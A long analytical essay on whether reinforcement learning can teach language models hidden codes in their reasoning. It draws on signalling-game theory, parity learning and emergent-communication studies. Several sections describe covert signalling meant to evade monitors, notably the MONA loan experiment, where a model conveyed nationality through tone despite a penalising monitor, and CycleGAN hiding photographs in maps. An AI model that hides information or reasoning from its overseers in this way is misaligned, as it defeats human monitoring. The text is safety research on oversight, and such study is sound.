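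At first the players make every choice with probability 1/2, so they start exactly on the saddle. Suppose the state is 1 and, by chance, the sender signals A and the receiver chooses act 1. The sender's urn for state 1 now contains two A balls and one B, so the sender will signal A with probability 2/3 in state 1 and still 1/2 in state 2. The strength $a$ is the difference between these probabilities, now 1/6. The receiver's strength $b$ is also 1/6. This one win has moved the players off the saddle and raised their chance of winning the next round from 1/2 to 1/2 + 1/72.

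Argiento and colleagues proved that the proportion of wins tends to 1 with probability 1, and that each of the two possible codes emerges half the time. Their formula for the chance of winning is equivalent to $1/2 + ab/2$. The difficult part of the proof was showing that the players can't get stuck where the signal carries no information. These points form a surface of equilibria that the paper calls "babbling". Off this surface, the players move away from it on average, and random variation stops them from settling on it.

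The theorem guarantees eventual success but sets no limit on how long it takes. In *Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game*, Barrett (2006) ran the two-state game 1,000 times for a million rounds each. Most runs had a success rate above 99.9 per cent, but three were still below 80 per cent. Those three also approached a full code when run for longer. Such delays occur partly because each new ball changes the odds less as the urns fill up, so a pair that learns little early on changes slowly afterwards.

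### Unequal states and partial codes

The guarantee depends on the states being equally likely. Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues call the two-state case "very special" in *Some dynamics of signaling games*. Under the replicator equation, if one state is more common than the other, players who start within a certain range of points never reach a code. The receiver ends up ignoring the signal and always choosing the act that suits the more common state. Argiento and colleagues saw the same result in simulations of urn learning but had not proved it.

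If the coin lands heads 80 per cent of the time, a reader who always guesses heads is right 80 per cent of the time. A mark should change that guess only if the writer is more than four times as likely to use it for tails as for heads. A slight correlation therefore no longer helps the reader, so there is a barrier even with no penalty and no plain text. This may matter for real reasoning, where one intermediate result is often much more likely than the others.

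Larger games can also settle on codes that only partly work. With three states, for example, two signals may both stand for state 1 while the third covers states 2 and 3. The receiver is always right in state 1 and guesses in the other two, so it succeeds two-thirds of the time. One of the two signals for state 1 is redundant, but the sender can't gain by using it for state 3, because the receiver would still take it to mean state 1. The receiver can't gain by reading it differently either, because the sender uses it only in state 1.

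Argiento and colleagues left open whether reinforcement could settle on such a code. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès proved that it can in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (2011). Their model allows any number of equally likely states and any number of signals. They showed that the expected reward rises on average and converges, and they identified partial codes that learning has a positive probability of ending in. In these codes a state may have several signals, or a signal may stand for several states, but a state with several signals shares none of them with another state. One of their examples achieves 80 per cent of the best possible success.

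Rising rewards therefore don't guarantee that learning ends with the best code. The uninformative starting point is a saddle point, so random variation can push the writer and reader away from it, but they can then stay at a partial code indefinitely.

Barrett used simulations to measure how often this happens. He counted a run as a failure if its success rate was below 80 per cent after a million rounds. With equal numbers of states and signals, 9.6 per cent of runs failed with three states, 21.9 per cent with four and 59.4 per cent with eight. With four states, more practice cut the failure rate from 95 per cent after 1,000 rounds to 32 per cent after 10,000, but 19 of 100 runs were still failing after 100 million. Even so, every run did better than chance.

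Two changes helped, and both have parallels in language models. Adding spare signals made partial codes less common. With three states, the failure rate fell from 12 per cent to 1.5 per cent with one extra signal, and to zero in 200 runs with two. A language model has many spare symbols. Removing a ball after each loss raised the success rate with four states from 78 to 99 per cent, although removing two balls lowered it to 76. Policy-gradient training similarly makes below-average traces less likely, so the basic urn results may overstate how often it would settle on a partial code.

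A partial code can still be worth using. The three-state code that succeeds two-thirds of the time beats plain text whenever the penalty exceeds 1/3. A monitored model might therefore adopt it and keep making mistakes that a better code would avoid.

### What the model leaves out

The one-bit model ignores shared weights. In the extreme case, a single number $w$ would set both strengths, and the chance of success would be $1/2 + w^2/2$. The gradient is then $w$ instead of $w/2$, so a strength of 0.001 reaches 1 in about 7 time units instead of 14. But the gradient is still 0 when $w$ is 0, so sharing weights makes a code develop faster but can't start one. Real networks are probably somewhere between fully separate and fully shared weights.

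Prior knowledge of language could help or hurt. It may give a letter such as S a useful meaning from the start, so that $a$ and $b$ begin well above 0. But the simple model assumes that the writer starts out using Q and Z equally often. In a real vocabulary Q may be extremely rare in that position, which slows learning in the same way as a small $s$. A language model might also be slightly more likely to write a symbol for heads but slightly more likely to read it as tails, and training would have to reverse one of these habits first.

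Many training methods also penalise a model for drifting from its original behaviour. If the model starts with no preference between the marks, a standard drift penalty with weight $\beta$ on both habits reduces the early growth rate from 1/2 to $1/2 - \beta$. A weight of 0.25 doubles the length of the plateau. Above 0.5, the saddle becomes a peak and small correlations die out. These weights are relative to a reward of 1 for a correct answer, so a penalty that has little effect on a very valuable code could suppress one that is only slightly useful.

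Neural networks can also fail in ways that urns cannot, because a network has to generalise to inputs it has not seen, while an urn keeps a separate tally for each state. *Emergent Communication* (2022) analysed signalling games between agents trained by deep reinforcement learning and traced most of the poor codes to overfitting while the agents adapted to each other. Limiting how closely the receiver fitted the sender's current behaviour led to better-structured codes. A code that works in training may therefore fail on new problems because it is too closely tied to particular examples.

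Finally, the reader in the one-bit model receives a reward after reading a single mark, but in the coin task the reward comes only after a series of flips, and one misread mark can make the answer wrong.

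## Can training find a solution when partial solutions earn nothing?

When a model is rewarded only after completing a series of flips, it can get better at most of them without earning more. In the worst case, every attempt fails and earns the same reward, so training can't use the rewards to improve the model.

GRPO, the method that Schulz and colleagues used, compares each answer only with other answers to the same prompt. The model writes a group of answers, and in the update answer $i$ gets the weight

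$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. If all the rewards are equal, no answer is better or worse than the average, so the weights are zero and the group teaches the model nothing. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of this kind of training, describes a run in which this happened for 156 steps. The task was far beyond the model, every attempt failed, and the reward stayed at exactly 0.000.

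Suppose that a working code appears once in 10,000 attempts and that everything else fails. A group of 16 attempts contains a working example with probability $1-(1-0.0001)^{16}$, or about 0.16 per cent. If one does turn up, it gets a weight of about 3.9, against −0.26 for each of the 15 failures, so it has a large effect. A code that is ten times rarer needs ten times as many attempts to appear as often. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) gave its model 16 attempts at each of 48 prompts per update. At 768 attempts per update, a code with a probability of one in 10,000 would appear about once every 13 updates.

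More randomness in sampling can also make rare text more likely. Suppose a model writes "heads" with probability 0.9999 and Q otherwise. Sampling at a temperature of 2 replaces each probability with its square root and rescales them, which raises the chance of Q to about 1 per cent. But the temperature affects every other word too. If the answer also needs 50 words that the model normally gets right 99 per cent of the time, the chance of getting each one right falls to about 91 per cent, and the chance of getting all 50 right falls from 61 per cent to 0.8 per cent. Overall, the chance of a working trace rises only from 6 in 100,000 to 8 in 100,000. With 100 such words, raising the temperature would reduce the chance of a working trace about fiftyfold.

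The zero-update problem applies to tasks where guessing almost never works, such as writing a program. In the coin task, a random guess is right half the time, so all 16 guesses in a group get the same task reward only about once in 33,000 groups. GRPO would therefore update the model on almost every group, but the updates would contain almost no information about the hidden encoding.

### The parity of five hidden bits

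Suppose the model sees five coins and has to say whether the number of heads is odd, which is called the parity of the five bits. It can't work this out silently, so it writes a mark for each coin and reads the marks back. As in the one-bit model, $a_i$ is the strength of the writing habit for coin $i$ and $b_i$ is the strength of the reading habit. The answer is right whenever the number of misread coins is even, which gives

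$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\prod_{i=1}^{5} a_i b_i$$

If all ten strengths are 0.1, the product is $10^{-10}$. The gradient on the first writing strength is

$$\frac{\partial P}{\partial a_1} = \frac{b_1}{2}\prod_{i=2}^{5} a_i b_i = 0.05 \times 10^{-8} = 5\times 10^{-10}$$

When the model is rewarded only for reading all five coins correctly, writing the first mark more consistently helps only if it also gets the other four right, and at this stage it is nearly guessing on all of them. Rewarding each coin separately would raise the gradient to 0.05, a hundred million times larger. With the single reward, a batch would need about $10^{18}$ traces for the signal to equal the random error, compared with 100 with separate rewards.

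Exact gradients would remove the sampling problem, but training would still be slow. The ten strengths would take about 25 million time units to grow from 0.1 to 1, compared with about 5 for the one-bit code. Growth from 0.1 to 0.2 would take 99.6 per cent of those 25 million units, and the success rate at 0.2 would still be only 50.000005 per cent. If the strengths started at 0.5, they would reach 1 in about 64 units.

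In practice, sampling noise would move the strengths faster than the gradient would, so training would in effect be searching blindly. With 256 traces per update and the step size assumed for the one-bit model, a strength would typically take about 2.5 million updates to drift randomly to 0.5.

These figures assume a separate convention for each coin. A real code would probably use the same mark for heads on every coin, so training on all five would reinforce the same two habits. That would make the gradient only five times larger.

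### Partial credit

The difficulty comes from asking for parity, since five hidden bits can be quite easy to learn with a different question. Suppose the model has to say whether most of the coins are heads, and still gets a reward only for the final answer. The gradient on the first writing strength is then about 0.007. A coin decides the majority whenever the other four split evenly, which happens three times in eight, so reading one coin slightly better makes the answer slightly more likely to be right even if the model is guessing on the rest. Partial solutions therefore earn some reward, which gives training the gradual path that parity lacks.

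Easier prompts can have the same effect. Suppose a fifth of the prompts have only one coin and the model uses the same convention on all prompts. The one-coin prompts alone contribute a gradient of 0.01 to the writing habit, and the convention the model learns from them then works on the five-coin prompts.

Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, turned this idea into a general condition. They treat reasoning as a series of choices between skills that the model already has. For each choice they compare the chance of eventual success when the model makes it with the chance when it does not:

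$$\rho = \frac{P(\text{success} \mid \text{choice made})}{P(\text{success} \mid \text{choice not made})}$$

When only the final answer is rewarded, training makes a choice more likely if $\rho$ is above 1 and less likely if it is below 1. In the paper's version of parity, the model decides whether to include or ignore each of $d$ bits in turn. If it starts out choosing at random, $\rho$ for the right choice is only $1 + 1/2^{d-1}$. For 50 bits, that exceeds 1 by about 2 parts in a million billion.

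If a model can sometimes recover from a mistake, the advantage of making the right choice need not shrink as the reasoning gets longer. For example, when the model recovers half the time, the right choice at least doubles its chance of success. Barzilai and colleagues proved that the number of training updates needed then grows at most with the square of the number of reasoning steps. They expect ordinary reasoning problems to resemble this case more than parity.

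Their condition applies directly to a model choosing between "heads" and "obverse", since it can already use both words. It is less informative about Q, because they assume that skills are fixed and training only changes how often the model uses each one. Reading Q as heads would be a new skill.

### What earlier theory found about parity

Parity has long been a standard hard case for gradient-based learning. Usually a network is given $n$ random bits and trained to output the parity of $k$ of them, without being told which $k$ matter. A guess that gets all but one of the $k$ positions right has no correlation with the correct answers, so training provides no signal that the guess is close. With 30 bits of which 4 matter, there are 27,405 possible sets. Picking one takes only about 15 bits of information, but the number of steps gradient methods need grows roughly as a power of $n$, with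 an exponent proportional to $k$. Counting bits therefore greatly understates the difficulty, as it does with Roger's name code.

Some complicated functions are easier because their simpler parts are useful too. Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, studied functions such as

$$x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$$

where each $x$ is 1 or −1. The first term correlates with the output by itself, so a network can learn it first and then use it to find the second term and then the third. They proved that networks of a certain regular kind can learn such functions in a number of steps that grows only polynomially, whereas the last term alone would be a parity with no easier stages. *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) describes how later work generalised this to staircases with larger steps. The "leap complexity" of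 a function is the largest number of new variables that learning must add at once, when it takes the best available route.

These theorems apply to codes only by analogy, because they are about networks that learn from labelled examples, whereas in a chain of thought the model also produces the text it learns from. Still, a training set with one-, two- and three-flip problems resembles a staircase, while a set with only long problems resembles an isolated parity.

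Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, studied what happens inside a network before it learns a parity. In their main set of experiments, which used 10 to 30 bits with two to four of them relevant, accuracy usually stayed near chance for a long time and then rose abruptly. They found that the weights moved steadily towards the solution throughout this plateau. Two other results also suggest that the network wasn't searching at random until it got lucky. None of their million trials finished very early, as a few should have under random search, and the time a network took depended much more on its starting weights than on which examples it saw.

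Barak and colleagues also analysed a simplified network in which the gradient on each relevant weight is the product of the other relevant weights, the same form as in the five-coin calculation. With exact gradients, its error rate is at least 49 per cent for nearly all of its training time. As in the one-bit model, a flat reward is poor evidence that no code is forming, and it would be better to measure how strongly the marks correlate with the coins. However, reinforcement learning may not make the same hidden progress during a plateau. Barak and colleagues gave the network the right answer to every example, whereas reinforcement learning has to estimate the gradient from the model's own attempts. When the signal is as weak as in the five-coin case, those estimates may be only noise.

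### Amplifying rare solutions

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) showed that reinforcement learning can quickly solve parity, the problem of telling whether a string of bits has an odd or even number of 1s, if the model already produces a good method occasionally. The researchers first trained small transformers on 50-bit problems. A quarter of the examples listed the running result after each bit, and the rest gave only the answer. Even after about ten million examples, the model's most likely reply was short and no more accurate than a guess. Reinforcement learning then raised accuracy to 100 per cent almost immediately, and the replies grew longer.

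In the simplest case, the model keeps its correct replies after each round and trains on them. Long replies are always correct and short ones are correct half the time, so if the share of long replies is $p$, their share of the next training set is

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)/2} = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

This doubles the odds of a long reply in every round. Once more than a third of replies are long, the model will produce a long reply if it always picks the most likely next token. If one reply in 10,000 is long at the start, reaching that share would take only 13 rounds. But the model has to produce a long reply before training can amplify it. Tsilivis and colleagues used 3,200 samples per round with this method. If one reply in 10,000 is long, only about 27 per cent of rounds that size would contain a long reply.

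Their hardest experiment was multiplying seven-digit numbers, with worked solutions in a tenth of the examples. The initial training never taught the model the long method, and reinforcement learning could not make up for this. In the coin task, "obverse" resembles a rare but complete solution, but Q is like the multiplication case because the model has no working method that uses it when it first appears.

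The experiment is also relevant to whether a monitored model could do without written notes. Even a shallow transformer can represent 50-bit parity, but Tsilivis and colleagues found that networks trained on answers alone did not learn it in any reasonable time, though they eventually learned parity for 11 or 12 bits. So even if a model is able to compute something silently, training won't necessarily teach it to do so. These were small networks trained from scratch, and large pre-trained models might do better.

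A poor starting point can also send training towards the wrong solution. In an example from Barzilai and colleagues, the prompt is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the model writes two numbers. Writing "1, 1" always succeeds, "2, 2" succeeds only when the prompt is 1, and mixed pairs always fail. If the model writes 1 with probability $p$ at each step, starting with 1 succeeds with probability $p$, and starting with 2 succeeds with probability $(1-p)/2$. Starting with 2 is therefore more successful when $p$ is below $1/3$. In that case, training settles on "2, 2" and is right half the time, even though "1, 1" is just as short and the model sometimes writes it. The two numbers have to match, as writing and reading do in a code, so training can reinforce a common habit over a better one. The proof assumes that the model trains only on its successes, with very large batches and no penalty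 for drifting from the starting model.

### Can reinforcement learning go beyond the base model?

If reinforcement learning can only amplify what a model already does, it should not be able to discover an entirely new encoding. Researchers disagree about whether this limit exists. They often test it with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on maths, programming and visual problems. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more problems than its trained version with 128 attempts each. Lucky guesses do not seem to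 explain this, because the researchers read the base model's reasoning for 25 very hard maths problems it had solved and found at least one valid chain of thought for 24. They concluded that reinforcement learning had made good reasoning more frequent without adding new kinds. Training on the output of a stronger model, by contrast, did extend what a model could solve.

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) also notes that, mathematically, training of this sort can't make a model produce an output whose initial probability is exactly zero. This rules out very little, since a language model normally gives every possible text some tiny probability, including a text full of Qs. The practical limit is the number of attempts a developer can run, and partial credit can raise the probability of the full solution long before it appears.

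Sun and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that training can find a solution when partial solutions earn nothing. They tested a model with four billion parameters on programming puzzles in an invented language. On one family of puzzles, it solved none of the 100 test problems in 128 attempts each, and ordinary GRPO training made no progress. They then rewarded programs for the share of test cases they passed, which helped for about 100 steps before levelling off with almost no complete solutions. After they switched back to rewarding only complete solutions, the success rate stayed below 1 per cent for about 450 steps and then jumped to nearly 100 per cent. Saving successful attempts and reusing them in training made the jump happen sooner.

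Zero successes in 12,800 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of about one in 4,000, so the experiment can't show that the base model had no chance. But at that rate GRPO would have sampled a success about every five or six updates, so its failure suggests that the true rate was much lower. I find this fairly convincing evidence that partial credit can lead a model to solutions it would not have found in any practical number of attempts.

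The same method failed on a harder family of puzzles, where the model passed a few more test cases but never solved a whole problem. An easier set of puzzles could replace the partial credit only if it required similar skills. Practice at recognising patterns helped the model with the original family, but practice on equally difficult number puzzles did not.

*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) found a similar dependence on easier problems. The model had to find a route through a network with ten branches of ten points each, and at first it never succeeded. Four training methods failed, including one that encourages varied answers and two that reward individual steps. The step rewards were meant to measure how much a step improved the chance of success, but that chance was zero before and after every step. Using stronger models to judge the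 steps produced non-zero rewards, but the trained model still failed and often repeated the same characters.

Adding networks with five branches of five points to the training problems let the model solve the hard ones, without any change to the algorithm. Two easier mixtures did not help. With only two branches, the model learned to check two and stop, and with very short branches it learned to look the answer up. When Prakash and Buvanesh included all the difficulty levels, the model also solved the hard problems. They tested one small model on one kind of task, but the result probably applies to codes too, because a notation that helps on short problems could develop there. Developers often train on problems of mixed difficulty, so a code could appear first on the easier ones.

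Several papers suggest that the two sides are partly describing different situations. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training can build new abilities by improving steps that the model already sometimes gets right. If a solution needs five steps and the model gets each right 30 per cent of the time, it solves about 0.24 per cent of problems. Raising each step to 90 per cent brings this to 59 per cent, which would look like a new ability in a test with few attempts. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 internal features whose measured contribution to reasoning was indistinguishable from zero early in training and clearly positive by the end. This is evidence that the model changed internally, although the features may have contributed from the start by an amount too small to measure. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement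 Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes an emerging consensus that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens what a model can already do, but may produce new behaviour near the edge of its abilities.

An arbitrary code may be further from that edge than the puzzles were. The puzzle language was new to the model, but the prompt explained it, and a program interpreted every attempt in the same way throughout training. Q has no such fixed meaning, because the way the model interprets the letter may change while it is still learning when to write it.

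## Does it matter whether the reader can send gradients back to the writer?

So far the writer has learned only from reward. Many networks that pass information to each other train differently. The writer sends a number instead of a word, and the training procedure works out how a slight change in that number would have changed the reader's error. If $m$ is the number, $E$ the error and $\theta$ the writer's weights, the chain rule gives

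$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial E}{\partial m}\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial \theta}$$

The first factor comes from the reader and exists for every number in the message, so a message of a thousand numbers gets a thousand separate corrections. Words can't be corrected this way, because no word lies 1 per cent of the way from "heads" to "Q". The model picks one word according to its probabilities, and the reward can only make that pick more or less likely.

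### Why a faint continuous signal can grow

A small change to the one-bit model shows what the gradients add. Let $x$ be 1 for heads and −1 for tails. The writer sends $m = ax$, the reader guesses $y = bm$, and the error is $(x-y)^2$, which equals $(1-ab)^2$. Training moves the two strengths in the directions

$$-\frac{\partial E}{\partial a} = 2b(1-ab), \qquad -\frac{\partial E}{\partial b} = 2a(1-ab)$$

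Each habit's gradient still depends on the other habit, and both gradients are zero when $a$ and $b$ are 0. A continuous channel therefore has the same saddle as a channel of words.

A weak signal is noisier in words than in numbers. A writer that uses words, with a strength of 0.001, writes Q for 50.05 per cent of heads and 49.95 per cent of tails, and that difference takes about a million traces to distinguish from chance. A writer that uses numbers, with the same strength, sends 0.001 for every head and −0.001 for every tail. This signal is just as faint but consistent, so a single coin is enough to compute the exact gradient.

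Noise in the channel brings back part of the problem. If random noise with a standard deviation of 1 hides the 0.001, the reader again needs about a million examples. The writer doesn't, because training calculates the reader's response to the number directly. When $b$ is 0.001, the noise changes the writer's gradient by only about one part in a thousand, so the writer can strengthen its signal until the reader can detect it.

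The reader must still respond to the message at least slightly. A new network usually does, whether the message is a number or a word, because its random weights make the output depend a little on every input. But training can exploit a much weaker response when the channel is continuous than when it is discrete.

### Photographs hidden in maps

*CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) describes an example of this. One network was trained to turn aerial photographs into maps, and another to turn maps into photographs. The generated maps had to look real to a separate network, and the second network had to recover the original photograph from the map alone. The recovered photographs were nearly identical to the originals, even though a map normally leaves out too much detail for exact recovery. They even included black dots on a roof that looked solid grey in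 the map.

Without being given an encoding scheme, the first translator had stored the missing details in fine, faint patterns, which became visible when Chu and colleagues amplified the contrast. Random changes to the map of about three brightness levels out of 256 did nearly the maximum damage to the recovered photograph, and compressing the map as a JPEG also ruined the recovery. The researchers did not measure the hidden information in bits, but it was enough to restore most of the detail in a photograph.

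They also edited a tree into a photograph, first in one place and then in another, and recorded how the map changed each time. When they added both changes to the original map, the second translator drew both trees. When they weakened one of the changes, its effect shrank roughly in proportion. If the same was true early in training, a pattern at a tenth of its full strength would already have reduced the error a little, giving training the gradual path that Q lacks.

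Training probably first found the encoding through a general weakness of neural networks, whose outputs can change a great deal in response to tiny, well-chosen changes in their inputs. The second translator became more sensitive to such changes during training, since the change needed to make it draw a chosen photograph kept shrinking. The writer and the reader were adapting to each other, and they had to keep the encoding hidden because the judging network penalised maps that looked wrong. This is steganography even on the narrow definition, but gradients reached every pixel of the cover image.

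### Agents with and without gradients between them

A year earlier, *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) had compared the two kinds of feedback. In both versions, the agents began with no agreed meanings for their messages. In one, each agent estimated how much reward each message would bring and usually sent the one with the highest estimate. In the other, the agents exchanged real numbers during training, so that gradients could pass from the receiver to the sender. After training, they sent a single bit in place of each number.

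In one game, two agents each saw a handwritten digit and had to name the other's. They could send one bit per step, only four of the bits arrived in time to be useful, and the reward came at the end. Identifying one of ten digits takes at least 3.3 bits, so the agents needed all four. Agents that passed gradients to each other and shared one set of weights found a working binary code, while agents that learned from reward alone failed.

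The gap was smaller in a puzzle about prisoners who communicate by flipping a light switch. With three prisoners, every version learned the best strategy within 5,000 attempts, though agents that passed gradients and shared weights learned it fastest. With four, the reward-only agents with separate weights did no better than agents that could not communicate. So agents can learn a small code from reward alone, and sharing weights helps, as the one-bit model predicts.

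Foerster and colleagues explained the difference with a simplified game. Until a convention exists, the sender's rewards and penalties cancel out on average, whatever it sends. The gradient passed back from the receiver need not cancel out, because it also depends on what the receiver saw and did. However, this gradient is multiplied by how much the receiver's estimate changes with the message, so a receiver that completely ignored the channel would give the sender no gradient.

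They also found that adding noise during training was essential. Without it, the senders' numbers bunched in the middle of the range, where rounding each one to a bit would lose the differences between them. Noise forced the numbers into two well-separated groups. A faint continuous signal can guide training, but it has to become strong before it can be converted into discrete symbols without being lost.

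### Starting one habit without the other

Some remedies don't require passing gradients between agents. Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019), in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, kept the messages discrete and trained the agents separately. They attributed the usual failures to the chicken-and-egg difficulty, which they called a joint exploration problem. They also noted that ignoring the channel can be a stable outcome when the listener already has one clearly best action, as with the coin that usually lands heads. Rewarding randomness to encourage exploration makes this worse, because it pushes the speaker back towards meaningless messages.

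Their remedy was to encourage each habit separately. One added incentive made the speaker send different messages in different situations, and the other made the listener act differently after different messages. Neither specified what any message should mean. In the one-bit model, this amounts to moving $a$ or $b$ away from 0 without specifying the direction.

One experiment tested these incentives in a game where the speaker saw one handwritten digit and sent one of 20 symbols, and the listener saw another digit and had to give the sum of the two. Without the incentives, none of 50 runs learned to communicate. With an incentive for the listener alone, 88 per cent of runs did, and with one for the speaker alone, 98 per cent did. With both, all 50 runs learned to communicate.

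Eccles and colleagues also measured how much each agent could gain from using the channel, given the other's behavior at the time. Without the incentives, both potential gains stayed low throughout training. When only the listener was encouraged, the speaker's potential gain rose first and the listener's followed. When only the speaker was encouraged, the listener's rose first. This is direct evidence for the chicken-and-egg argument, since each agent had more to gain from learning to use the channel once the other had a habit of using it.

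Results were more modest in a longer game, where one agent could find treasure but not reach it, and the other could reach it but had to search four tunnels. Communication emerged in 28 per cent of runs without the incentives and 94 per cent with both. Many of the successful pairs settled on a partial code, for instance one that covered only one tunnel, so the listener had to search the rest.

Later work still treats getting started as difficult. *Inductive Bias for Emergent Communication in a Continuous Setting* (2023) applied the same kind of incentive to messages made of real numbers, because agents may otherwise ignore the channel. *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (2025) describes learned protocols as needing many samples, because a sparse and noisy reward makes it hard to tell which messages helped. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*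 (2026), the speaker learns only from successful rounds, but the listener sees the correct answer after a failure. Seeing the answer helps the listener learn any pattern already present in the speaker's choices much more efficiently than a single reward for the whole exchange would.

### A language model that signals through tone

All these agents began with no language, whereas a pre-trained language model already varies its words with the situation, and its answers already depend on what it reads. To some extent, it starts with both of the behaviors that Eccles and colleagues had to encourage. The question is whether those behaviors are enough for reward alone to build a hidden signal.

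In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested this with simulated loan applications. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash first rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. A frozen copy of the model penalised any mention of nationality in the rewrite. The researchers designed the data so that the correct decision always matched the applicant's nationality but matched the sign of their cash flow only 70 per cent of the time. One bit about nationality was therefore enough for a perfect score.

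The model learned to pass on that bit through ordinary reinforcement learning. It scored higher than it could have without using nationality, while its average penalty from the monitor stayed below 0.002 out of 1. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the decisions changed too. In one example, the model wrote a fairly positive summary for a Welsh applicant. For an English applicant with the same finances, who should be rejected according to the data, it stressed how little money was left each month.

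No gradient passed from the decision back to the summary's wording. The signal could start because the model already tended to reject applicants with discouraging summaries. If a few summaries of English applicants happened to be gloomier than usual, the decisions about those applicants were more often correct, and the reward could strengthen the tendency to write gloomier summaries for English applicants. In another experiment, Farquhar and colleagues rewarded the summary according to a frozen model's decision, and the writer still learned to convey nationality through tone, which confirmed that the reader didn't have to adapt.

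They also used a frozen decision-maker to test how much the original strategy depended on coordination as it developed. At first the strategy needed little coordination between the summary and the decision. Later, training found a better strategy that did need it. This is the best evidence so far for Roger's suggestion that a model could start with signals it can already read and move on to ones it has to learn. But the experiment covers only a single bit, and a later strategy that requires coordination isn't necessarily an arbitrary code.

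*Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025) froze the listener for the opposite reason, to stop it from adapting to a speaker's new usages. Freezing the reader prevents new conventions, but the loan experiment shows that the writer can still exploit existing associations. Freezing also can't be applied to a chain of thought, which has no separate reader.

In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so that it rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The model still left nationality out and conveyed it through tone, even though stating it openly would have earned more reward. The researchers thought this was probably because the model had rarely mentioned nationality before training. Changes of tone were more common than plain statements, so here the exploration problem favoured the hidden signal.

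Tone is closer to "obverse" than to Q, since another reader can understand it without a key. A person might not suspect anything from one discouraging summary, but could see the pattern by comparing several. The experiment shows that reward can turn a small existing association into a useful signal, but not that it can give meaning to a symbol that had none.

Farquhar and colleagues noted that in earlier demonstrations, researchers had generally suggested the scheme to the model or, as in *Hidden in Plain Text* (Mathew and colleagues, 2024), trained several models with an unusual mixture of reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. They believed their own demonstration was the first from a standard reinforcement-learning setup for language-model agents.

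The researchers also tried an auction game with two separate agents, each with a private spending limit. Both agents would have earned more over a series of auctions if they had agreed to let the one with the higher limit win cheaply. They sometimes tried codes for their limits, such as opening with a bid of 0.0001 when the limit was high and 0.01 when it was low. Their rewards rose when they coordinated, but they always went back to bidding up to their limits. The researchers attributed this to the long episodes and the simultaneous updates to both agents. Competition may also have contributed, since an agent could gain in a single auction by breaking the agreement.

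Two copies of one model may have an easier start, because similar models already seem to share part of a convention. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026), researchers told models to invent a covert language for describing images. When the sender and receiver each invented the language separately, pairs with similar architectures understood each other better than mixed pairs. However, these models received explicit instructions and no training. An overseer model understood the messages poorly, but nobody had told it that they were in a covert language, so this is weak evidence about a monitor that knows to look for one.

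### One model reading its own words

In a chain of thought, the same weights write and read the text, as in the more successful versions of Foerster and colleagues' games, and the model already knows a language, as in the loan task. But gradients still cannot pass back through the choice of each word, so when a wrong answer follows "Flip 2: Q", the training procedure cannot calculate that Q should have been slightly more like Z.

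However, gradients can also reach the model's earlier computation without passing through the written words. While a transformer processes the third flip, it can use internal values that it computed at the second, and the gradient from the answer passes back through those values. Training can therefore improve them smoothly, even though it has to choose the written words by trial and error. If training penalises plain words, the model may be more likely to learn to compute the answer internally than to develop a new code.

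The route has a limited length because internal values from one layer at an earlier position can affect only higher layers at later positions, so a long calculation eventually runs out of layers. Writing a word gets around this limit because the model reads the word from the first layer again, so a long shell game requires writing.

### Would reasoning in vectors restore the smooth path?

A model could reason without choosing words by feeding its internal state back in as the next input. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system, called Coconut, built from the small language model GPT-2. Each reasoning step is a vector, a long list of numbers, and gradients can flow back from the answer through every step. If the only obstacle were that choosing words blocks gradients, the model should have learned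 useful vectors from questions and answers alone.

It did not. Trained in this way on school-level maths problems, Coconut scored 14.4 per cent, compared with 16.5 per cent for a model that answered without intermediate reasoning. It reached 34.1 per cent only when the researchers started with written solutions and replaced the steps with vectors one stage at a time. A model that used ordinary written reasoning scored 42.9 per cent.

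| Training on the maths problems | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9% |
| Vectors, introduced in stages | 34.1% |
| Blank "pause" tokens, introduced in stages | 24.1% |
| Answer only | 16.5% |
| Vectors, without stages | 14.4% |

The pause tokens carry no information from one step to the next, so their score suggests that some of the benefit came from silent computation and the staged training itself. The vectors added about ten points more. At each stage the model had to learn only a small replacement for something that already worked, guided by the remaining written steps. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) attributes the need for stages to the lack of correct vectors to train on directly.

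Training without stages may have failed because a gradient through several steps contains the product of their sensitivities. If the model barely uses each vector at first, this product is tiny, much as in the five-coin parity problem, where training hit a long plateau even with exact gradients. Hao and colleagues did not test this explanation.

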